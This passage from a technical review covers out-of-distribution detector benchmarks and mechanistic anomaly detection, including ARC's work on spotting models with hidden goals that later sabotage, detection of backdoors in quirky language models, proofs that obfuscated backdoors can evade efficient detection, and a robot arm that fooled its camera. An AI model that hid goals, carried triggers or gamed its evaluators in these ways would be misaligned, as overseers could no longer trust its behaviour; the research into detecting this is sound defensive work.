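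Each benchmark has near-OOD and far-OOD images. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near-OOD images as differing from the familiar ones only in class, and far-OOD images as also differing obviously in style or subject matter. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images come from MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

ImageNet's classes are too varied for that definition, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD data sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near group consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet collection. The far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and a varied set called OpenImage-O. On ImageNet, detectors therefore score lower on near-OOD images partly by definition.

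### Results on the same networks and images

Park and colleagues ran FOLD, which measures curvature in feature space, on all four benchmarks. The table gives averages over the four. The GradNorm row shows the same kind of average, taken from Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs, and has no FPR95 because their main comparison uses only AUROC.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Cost beyond running the network |
|---|---|---|---|
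| FOLD | 0.872 | 42.4% | almost none |
| ReAct | 0.863 | 47.7% | almost none |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.862 | 43.2% | stores and searches the training features |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.855 | 43.8% | long setup and slower scoring |
| Energy score | 0.854 | 50.0% | almost none |
| Confidence | 0.844 | 48.7% | none |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.725 | 63.7% | class averages and a covariance matrix |
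| GradNorm | 0.723 | – | almost none with the last-layer formula |

FOLD had the highest average AUROC here, but its lead over ReAct and nearest neighbours was about 0.01. It tied on FPR95 with ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features. On ImageNet-1K, ReAct had an AUROC of 0.872 against FOLD's 0.857. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had a lower FPR95 than FOLD, 27.5% against 29.4%. AutoFOLD, which chooses its exponent without OOD images, had an average AUROC of 0.862, the same as nearest neighbours.

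FOLD's clearest advantage is that it needs few computing resources, since it doesn't have to store training features. It also works well with ReAct, and the two together averaged 0.879.

FOLD's gain over confidence depends on the type of image. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, FOLD's AUROC was 0.935 on the scenes of Places365, compared with 0.889 for confidence, but on the house numbers of SVHN the two were almost equal, at 0.916 and 0.915. Scores that include feature size showed the opposite pattern in the CIFAR-10 tests of Huang and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, where they beat the energy score on house numbers but not on scenes. This fits with the fact that FOLD works best on CIFAR-10 when it removes feature size completely.

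### GradNorm on CIFAR and ImageNet

GradNorm's average is low, but its performance differs greatly between benchmarks. The ranks below are out of the 20 post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, or 19 on ImageNet-1K.

| Familiar data | GradNorm, near / far | Confidence, near / far | GradNorm's rank, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 19th / 19th |
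| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 15th / 17th |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.728 / 0.843 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 15th / 15th |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.730 / 0.903 | 0.760 / 0.852 | 13th / 6th |

GradNorm is barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K it detects far-OOD images better than confidence does. This may be partly because GradNorm multiplies its confidence term by the length of the feature vector. Park and colleagues argue that on simple data sets the vector's direction is enough to separate the classes, so its length mostly adds noise. Images within an ImageNet class vary more, and there the length carries useful information.

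The data set can't be the whole explanation, because GradNorm has also done well on CIFAR-10. Igoe and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.995 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 0.576 over four far-OOD data sets, one of which is SVHN. If GradNorm had reached 0.995 on SVHN in their tests, the other three would have to average 0.44, which is worse than guessing. More likely, GradNorm did much worse on SVHN with their network, which would mean that two networks trained on the same images can give very different results.

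### Kernel scores and other networks

Fang and colleagues separately tested their kernel PCA detector against most of the same methods, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. They used the OOD data sets from GradNorm's original tests, so the AUROCs below aren't comparable with those above.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.930 | 0.864 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.910 | 0.889 |
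| GradNorm | 0.876 | 0.885 |
| Energy score | 0.862 | 0.879 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Confidence | 0.820 | 0.871 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.907 |

Kernel PCA does well on both networks but is best on neither. The Mahalanobis distance ranks last on one network and first on the other, and ReAct does the reverse. Kernel PCA seems to contain information that ReAct lacks, because combining them raised the AUROC on ResNet-50 to 0.968. Combining GradNorm with ReAct gave 0.942.

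The ranking of two detectors can reverse even between networks with the same architecture. On the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, which classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, ReAct accepted 42.5% of OOD images (FPR95) and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 71.9%. Müller and Hein used the same five OOD data sets with another ResNet-50, whose accuracy is 80.9%. On that network, ReAct accepted 99.4% of OOD images and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 49.5%.

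Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks but did not include GradNorm or FOLD. The Mahalanobis distance with rescaled features had the lowest average FPR95, at 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 51.0% for ReAct and 52.7% for confidence. Beyond ResNet-50, FOLD was tested on ImageNet-1K with four other convolutional networks, where its AUROC averaged 0.870, compared with 0.863 for the largest logit.

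### Which detector suits which network?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier investigated why a detector succeeds on one network and fails on another. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch using three methods. The first used ordinary cross-entropy with an added output for confidence, the second taught the network to estimate its confidence during training, and the third let it abstain for a penalty. They also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They compared 22 scores using four in-distribution data sets, six OOD data sets and five random seeds.

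They sorted the OOD data sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the familiar data in the features of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Their measures average the risk of accepting a wrong answer over all thresholds. Instead of naming one winner, they report the group of scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best. These are the scores that appeared most consistently in the top groups:

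| Shift | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy score, largest logit | no clear leader; regret and PCA among the winners |
| Mid | similarity to a typical class member, distance to the decision boundary, energy score | kernel PCA |
| Far | similarity to a typical class member, distance to the decision boundary, nearest neighbours combined with energy | regret, ViM, distance from the main feature directions |

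Kernel PCA and the regret score of Bibas and colleagues did well on the vision transformer, but neither was among the most frequent top performers on VGG-13. On the transformer, GradNorm was in the top group only when TinyImageNet was the familiar data and the test images were far-OOD. Scores based on the predicted probabilities were best on both architectures at ranking the network's correct answers above its errors on familiar images.

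Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these results to neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their average and the averages line up with the class weights. VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 on their measure of this alignment, where zero is perfect, and the transformer scored between 0.85 and 1.27. Comparing an input with a typical class member works well when each class is a tight cluster. Gradient and reconstruction scores did relatively better when collapse was weaker. If the ImageNet networks in OpenOOD are less collapsed than the CIFAR-10 ones, this could also help explain GradNorm's change in rank.

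They then used eight measurements of collapse, taken from VGG-13 networks, to predict a shortlist of detectors for ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single detector did. But the shortlist contained about 8 of the 22 detectors, and someone without OOD images couldn't tell which of them was best. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

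### Are these detectors answering the wrong question?

The rankings may be unstable for a more fundamental reason, which is that training a classifier does not require it to learn what would identify an unfamiliar input, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A low-confidence detector measures how confidently the classifier assigns a familiar label, and a feature-distance detector measures how unusual the input's features are, but neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution.

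Confidence fails in two ways. It can be low for familiar images that are ambiguous, such as an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used only such images as the familiar data, the AUROC against photographs of unknown classes fell to about 0.6. Confidence can also be high for unfamiliar images. On the striped patterns in Textures, every confidence-based score in the study performed close to chance.

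Feature distances fail when the network hasn't learned to distinguish the new inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

Even when the features do differ, it may be unclear which differences matter for detection. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by over 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images, and the best directions for one OOD data set made detection worse on others.

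Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and OOD inputs to estimate how well the features could separate the two. The classifier still made errors on difficult data sets, which they call irreducible errors. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet images, the AUROC was below 0.95.

Common remedies don't remove the problem. One is to measure how much the prediction varies across all the weights that fit the training data. As more examples of familiar data are added, fewer weights fit, so this variation shrinks even though the unfamiliar inputs are just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

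Estimating the density of the familiar data doesn't directly measure whether an input is OOD either. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left describes the data very poorly, but it ranks larger values as less familiar and reaches 0.921. The best ranking depends on where the anomalies are, which we can't learn from the familiar data.

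Much of this argument applies to complexity scores. GradNorm, FOLD, kernel PCA and the last-layer regret all depend on the input only through its feature vector, so if a dog and a cat have the same feature vector, each score is the same for both. FOLD would also flag many ambiguous familiar images, because its curvature is high when the prediction is split between dissimilar classes, as it might be for a photograph of a desk and a mug. The kernel variance r(x) doesn't depend on the prediction, so ambiguity alone doesn't raise it, but it could still be high for a rare familiar image.

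Scores that use earlier layers might separate inputs that last-layer features can't, because two inputs with the same final features can have different Jacobians. The linear classifier of Li and colleagues used only last-layer features, so its errors don't limit these scores. BLOOD, which measures sensitivity between layers, beat confidence on the Yelp reviews, but its AUROC stayed below 0.65, and Igoe and colleagues found that gradients from earlier layers rarely helped.

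A detector that measures something other than distribution shift can still be useful if its scores usually separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. AUROCs above 0.9 show that this is often the case for far-OOD images. The mismatch matters most for near-OOD images, which the network is least likely to have learned to distinguish from in-distribution images.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. A blurred photograph of a dog differs from the training data, but a good classifier should still recognise it. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test that counted blurred, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet classes as familiar. On ImageNet-1K, the confidence detector's score fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images, while GradNorm's fell from 0.730 to 0.627. On far-OOD images, the confidence detector's score fell from 0.852 to 0.723 and GradNorm's from 0.903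 to 0.835. GradNorm seems less affected by changes in appearance, but both detectors lose much of their accuracy on near-OOD images.

### When anomalies are rare

Benchmarks use large numbers of OOD images, but anomalies may be very rare in deployment. Suppose a detector catches 60% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs, which is close to FOLD's average performance. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a million inputs produce:

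| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 100 | 60 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 60 of the 50,055 alarms are real, or about 0.12%. Someone checking them would examine over 800 normal inputs for every anomaly found. Catching all 100 anomalies would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.2%. For half the alarms to be real at the same 60% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.006%. FPR95 doesn't measure performance at such a strict threshold, and AUROC reflects it very little.

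Requiring two detectors to agree would help if they made independent mistakes. For two such detectors with the same error rates as this one, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.25% and the detection rate to 36%, so about 1.4% of alarms would be real. But if both scores mostly measure confidence, the detectors will raise false alarms on the same ambiguous images, and requiring agreement will remove few of them.

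## How does detecting unusual internal behaviour differ from detecting unusual inputs?

Distribution-shift benchmarks label an input as anomalous because of where it came from. Mechanistic anomaly detection is concerned with how the model arrives at its output, so an ordinary dog photograph can be anomalous if the model labels it correctly because of a watermark. Paul Christiano introduced the problem in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally but does not show in its output.

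### A diamond in a vault

Suppose several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The cameras will show a diamond if it stays where it is, but also if a robber swaps it for a good fake or tampers with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart by checking the model's output.

Christiano starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. A model that simulates physics might predict a stable picture in these situations because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture is just as stable, but only because the robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way. The usual explanation no longer applies, even if the fake is a perfect replica down to the last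 atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because only small disturbances act on them, but here a large disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model's loss is low, but for a different reason than the one behind its low average loss in training. The paper's example is a financial assistant that usually achieves low loss by making good decisions, but on one input does so by laundering money in a way the loss function doesn't detect.

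Erik Jenner and collaborators turn the idea into an experimental task with a function, a set of trusted inputs on which they assume it behaves normally, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. A detector may train on the untrusted inputs, but without labels. They note that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, so benchmarks have to use cases where the difference between normal and anomalous mechanisms seems intuitively clear.

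The choice of trusted set affects which behaviour counts as normal. Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. If the trusted set included such episodes, blocking the camera would count as normal.

### Four combinations of input and mechanism

The input and the mechanism that produces the output can each be ordinary or unusual. In all four cases below, the model predicts a picture of a diamond.

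| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | A quiet night when nobody enters the vault | A routine cleaning visit, during which the cleaner swaps the diamond for a fake |
| Odd input | A power cut, with the untouched diamond under red emergency lamps | A robber with unfamiliar tools, who plays the cameras an old recording |

A distribution-shift detector should flag the bottom row, while a mechanistic anomaly detector should flag the right-hand column. Suppose 1,000 inputs include 900 quiet nights, 90 power cuts, 5 dishonest cleaners and 5 robbers. A distribution-shift detector that perfectly separates usual from unusual inputs raises 95 alarms, 90 for power cuts and 5 for robbers, and misses all the cleaners. Its AUROC for detecting unusual mechanisms is only 0.70.

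Real detectors don't separate the cases this cleanly, because most use the network's own activations or derivatives, which depend partly on the mechanism. But last-layer scores such as GradNorm and FOLD could be almost the same for a quiet night and a dishonest cleaner if the features mostly represent the predicted picture.

In some language model examples, the input need not be unusual. In one of Christiano's, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written this because it lacks the fact, or because it represents the character as ignorant of it.

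### Explaining the usual behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to detect such cases with heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. For example, when N is a billion, about one in N whole numbers near e^N is prime. We should therefore expect about 1,000 primes among the 1,000N numbers that follow e^N, even though we may be unable to prove that the count lies between 500 and 2,000.

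A heuristic estimator, written G(Y | Π), is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π and returns a best guess of Y. Christiano and Hilton's paper illustrates it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5. Arguments for all twenty digits give the exact answer, 78.

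For a neural network, the quantity being estimated is the loss. Without any arguments about the network's structure, the estimator G should give a high loss, like that of an untrained network. A set of arguments Π explains the network's success if it makes the estimated average loss low. The test applies the same arguments to a new input x* on which the actual loss L(x*) is low. If the estimate G(L(x*) | Π) is also low, the usual reasons explain the success. If the estimate is high, the model has succeeded for some other reason, and the detector flags the input.

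A classifier that guesses evenly between ten classes has a loss of 2.3. Suppose the arguments lower the estimated average loss to 0.1, and two new inputs both have an actual loss of 0.05. If their estimated losses are 0.1 and 2.3, the detector accepts the first input and flags the second, although the model did equally well on both.

Tampering might also occur occasionally in the trusted data, so a complete explanation of that data would include it. Christiano therefore proposes a worst-case test, which flags a new case if any explanation that covers enough of the trusted data fails to cover the new case. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 70% of trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 29.9% because a lock stops the thief, and in 0.1% because a guard dog does. If people are confident only that tampering accounts for less than 1% of cases, any set of reasons covering at least 99%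 could be the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons cover 99.9%, but they can't explain a new case in which the dog saves the diamond, so the detector flags that case, just as it would flag equally rare tampering.

Unfamiliar good behaviour causes more serious false alarms. If the trusted data contain no robberies, a new defence against one is an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. Christiano suggests adding a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, but after a theft they agree only because the robber faked both readings. A detector could look for agreement that doesn't come from the diamond. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

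ARC also hopes to detect a model that behaves well in training only to serve a hidden goal, and later sabotages its task. It is hard to say whether the sabotage happens for a different "reason", because that depends on how broadly the good behaviour is explained. A narrow explanation would include the model's decision to give honest answers, so it would not cover the sabotage, where that decision is missing. But a broad explanation, that the model always does whatever serves its goal, would cover both.

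### The extra explanation an input needs

This proposal leads to a per-input complexity measure, the amount of explanation an input needs beyond what already explains the trusted data. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes a way to score explanations, called surprise accounting. It counts each computation an argument presents against that argument, which favours a short argument over an exhaustive calculation. A comment on that post likens the amount of explanation a rare event needs to conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another.

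We could write the score of an input x as the smallest value, over possible additional arguments a, of

cost(a) − log₂ P(behaviour at x | Π, a)

where P is the probability that the explanation assigns to what the model did. Suppose the usual explanation gives the predicted picture a probability of one in a million. Leaving that unexplained costs 20 bits. If an argument about a fake diamond costs 12 bits and raises the probability to one half, the total is 13 bits. A quiet night might cost only 1 bit because the usual explanation already predicts the picture.

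This score resembles the added norm in kernel regression, but it measures growth in an explanation of the network rather than in a fitted function. Unlike a gradient norm or a Hessian trace, it would depend directly on the steps that led to the output. But it could not distinguish good reasons from bad ones, since explaining a brilliant defence might take as many bits as explaining a theft.

Nobody can compute this score for a real network, because it needs an estimator that combines arguments sensibly, and Christiano and Hilton's team did not find one. For one simple problem, they proved that combining two estimates by linear regression requires a correlation that is #P-hard to calculate, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist. An estimator could also receive cherry-picked arguments, such as one that adds up only the positive terms of a sum.

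They suggest modelling the distribution of the network's activations. The simplest version fits a Gaussian to each layer and flags activations far outside it, much like existing detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance. They expect that explaining arbitrary behaviour will take a much richer model.

ARC's more recent work concentrates on finding explanations at all. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC now aims to predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, at least as accurately as sampling would. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, ARC's returning executive director, explains that this is far away for large models. We can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but we can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

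Christiano describes the plan as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

Another difficulty, raised in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that there is little reason for a search for the best explanation of low loss to use any of the explanation's limited capacity on a hidden goal that doesn't affect the loss. In a 2026 comment on that work, a researcher who had returned to ARC reported much clearer answers to most such questions than in 2025, but was unsure whether critics would find them more comforting.

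### Quirky language models

Researchers can test simple detectors without a theory of explanation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned language models to be "quirky". The models learned to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The rule still gave the right answer to some questions. The questions covered topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text.

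In EleutherAI's first tests, published in 2023, the detector trained on easy Alice questions and then had to separate Alice from Bob on hard ones. It used small classifiers to predict the model's answer from each layer's activations. An anomaly score based on these predictions had an average AUROC of 0.95.

A detector could get a perfect score on that task just by recognizing the name in the prompt. EleutherAI therefore made a harder version with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve other names from each group. Detection got worse on many of the datasets.

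The researchers tried two main kinds of feature. One was the activations themselves. The other came from attribution patching, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the network's activity took its average value. The estimate multiplies that change in activity by the gradient of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. If an activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in the answer is −1. (Neither kind of feature records responses to changes in the weights, which functional attribution uses.)

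In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared these detectors on two models of similar size, Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor in the table compares how tightly the trusted examples cluster around an input with how tightly they cluster around its neighbours.

| Average AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
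|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, scored as a batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Performance varied widely between tasks. On each of Llama's five arithmetic tasks, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97, but on each of its other tasks they averaged close to chance or below. This is partly because Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour on three of those other tasks, so there was little to detect. Llama did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the population questions, but the detectors averaged only 0.494 there, compared with 0.909 for Mistral. The correct answers to the easy and hard population questions were distributed very differently, but this was equally true for Mistral.

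EleutherAI found that the distance between the average Alice and average Bob activations, relative to their overall variance, explained much of the difference. The two averages were closer together in Llama. Measuring this distance requires labelled Bob examples, so someone guarding against an unknown anomaly couldn't use it to predict whether a detector would work.

The most relevant test uses questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, because the output is then right and only how the model reaches it should differ. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on these questions for Mistral, slightly above the 0.790 for questions on which they disagree. Detection therefore doesn't depend on Bob being wrong. It might still depend on how the model represents Bob-like names rather than how it applies the faulty rule, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

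Batch scoring helps because the Bob examples may all shift the activations in the same direction. Suppose the activations vary along 1,000 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every anomaly is shifted by 2 along the same one. The average squared distance from the centre rises only from 1,000 to 1,004, while its standard deviation is about 45, so an anomaly scored on its own by this distance is almost impossible to detect (the AUROC is about 0.53). In a large batch that is half anomalies, the variance along the shifted direction doubles, which identifies the direction. Scoring each input by its position along it gives an AUROC of 0.92.

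If 1% of the batch is anomalous, the variance rises by only 4%, so most of the gain may disappear when anomalies are rare. Using a batch also can't help with the first dangerous output, because the detector needs other examples of the same anomaly.

Gradient norms, the feature in these experiments closest to the complexity measures of earlier sections, did poorly. EleutherAI measured the gradient norm for each attention head in Mistral and scored the results as a batch, which gave an average AUROC of 0.688, the lowest of the batch-scored features. More elaborate descriptions of the activations also helped little. On Llama, counting the learned features that had never been active on trusted data gave 0.737, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

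Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. EleutherAI had already given the work lower priority because even clearly quirky behaviour in Llama was not always reliably detectable.

### When is detection provably possible?

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler problem in which the anomaly is defined exactly. An attacker picks a function f from a known class and a distribution of inputs, from which a trigger x* is then drawn at random. The attacker replaces f with a function f* from the same class that gives a different answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the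 trigger, and has to say which.

The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, their roles could be swapped, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise can't. The defender wins by repeatedly learning a new function from about 1/(5ε) examples of the given function's behaviour, then taking a majority vote of these functions on the suspicious input. Small samples rarely include an input whose output the attacker changed, so most votes give the original answer.

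For a VC dimension of d = 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million (ε = 0.000001), each vote uses about 200,000 examples, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 99.85% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, each vote uses only 200 examples and the guarantee is worthless. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

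The defender can also average over functions close to the suspicious one, giving less weight to those that differ from it on more inputs. In theory, this works almost as well, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs barely changes which functions are nearby, and their average output at the trigger still reflects the original function.

The result changes when the defence must be computationally efficient. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no efficient test can tell the trigger from an ordinary input. This rules out an efficient universal detector, although ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit.

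For decision trees, a per-input complexity measure is enough for the defence. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them. The defence rejects an input if its leaf is too deep.

Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and k* in the altered one. The two trees give different answers on every input that passes the same checks as the trigger in both trees. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(k + k*)) of all inputs, and this share can't exceed ε. If ε = 2^(−40), then k + k* must be at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more at most 0.1% of the time, so the trigger's depth is almost certainly below 20 in the original tree and therefore above 20 in the altered one. A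 depth threshold of 20 catches at least 99.9% of triggers and falsely rejects at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

The defence evaluates the tree once and needs no training examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. They also show that a similar idea can fail for logical formulas. One of their backdoored formulas gives the wrong answer on a single input, the trigger, yet every combination of inputs to each gate occurs at least one time in eight. A detector that checks each gate separately would find nothing unusual, even though the combination of all the gates' values occurs only on the trigger.

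The theory fits hidden goals in trained models only loosely. Such a model need not misbehave on a randomly chosen input, and a defence that learns a new function might learn the same hidden goal. But developers have the training data and can watch the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In the circuit construction, a defender who also had the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

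## Can responses to small weight changes reveal an unusual internal mechanism?

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism in a network, slightly disturbing that mechanism should change the model's loss on both. If they rely on different mechanisms, one loss can rise while the other stays the same. A detector could therefore look for mechanistic anomalies without examining activations, by making many small random changes to the weights and flagging any input whose loss doesn't move together with the losses on trusted inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea, using a similarity measure called the loss kernel.

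### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the similarity of two inputs as the covariance of their losses when the weights vary:

K(x, x′) = Cov_w[ℓ(x; w), ℓ(x′; w)]

Here ℓ(x; w) is the loss on input x with weights w, and w is sampled from a distribution proportional to exp(−βL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where w* denotes the trained weights and L is the total training loss. A larger β favours weights that fit the training data, and a larger γ keeps the weights closer to w*.

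The diagonal entry K(x, x) is the variance of the loss at x. It is a per-input complexity measure because it describes how sensitive the model's performance on x is to small weight changes. An off-diagonal entry K(x, x′) is large when the losses at x and x′ rise and fall together. Dividing it by √(K(x, x) K(x′, x′)) gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

Adam and colleagues tested the diagonal by giving 1,000 ImageNet training images the wrong labels. The network had to memorise these images, and they expected only a narrow range of weights to preserve a memorised answer. The average loss variance was 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and the variance alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958. However, these images were in the training data, unlike most inputs a detector has to classify.

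To test the off-diagonal entries, they trained a small transformer on both addition and division modulo 97. If the two tasks used separate weights, the total loss would be the sum of one term for each set of weights. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the sampling distribution would split into two independent distributions, and the covariance between an addition problem and a division problem would be exactly zero. The measured covariances between tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. This was an easy test because each task had its own input symbols and so its own input weights, whereas mechanisms in larger networks often share weights.

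The losses on two inputs can be correlated even when the inputs don't share a mechanism. For example, random changes to the output weights can raise or lower the loss on all images with the same label together. Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly from ten steps of sampling on an untrained network, which has no learned mechanisms.

### A complexity measure for the whole model

The same kind of sampling can measure the complexity of an entire network. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) measure how the volume of weights near w* with loss within ε of the minimum changes as ε shrinks. This volume becomes proportional to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the region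 stretches along both axes, and λ is 1/4.

Specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved, so a smaller λ means a simpler network. If the loss curved upwards in every direction, λ would be half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many weight changes leave the function the same.

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient as

nβ (E_w[L̄(w)] − L̄(w*)), with β = 1/log n

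where L̄ is the average loss over the n training examples. This adds up how much the loss on each example rises, on average, when the weights move. The kernel's diagonal measures how much each loss fluctuates instead. Its sum over the training set estimates a related quantity called the singular fluctuation, which governs the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

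Each example's term in the estimate can also be used as a measure for that input. For small weight changes centred on w*, the loss at x rises on average by about ½ tr(H(x)S), where H(x) is the Hessian of that loss with respect to the weights and S is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. This is a weighted version of the Hessian trace, and Park and colleagues found that the Hessian trace is larger for OOD images.

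Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself, meaning the probability that randomly initialised weights land in the region around a trained network where its predictions barely change. They compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to do badly on a held-out set of images. The second classifier had the smaller volume, and so the greater complexity, even when they measured volume on training images that both networks handled equally well. A measure of this kind might one day show that a model has learned something hidden, as they hope, but it would not show which inputs activate it.

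### From loss traces to an anomaly score

Functional attribution evaluates inputs individually. The defender needs the trained network and a set of trusted data, but not the original training data. Keenan and colleagues split the trusted data in two, using one part to guide the sampling and the other as a reference.

The network's own prediction for each input serves as the label. For an image with a backdoor trigger, the loss therefore measures how strongly the network favors the answer it gave. Using the correct label would instead measure how badly the network fails at the ordinary task.

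They then sample weights with a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts at w* and repeatedly applies the update

w ← w − (s/2)(β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + √s η

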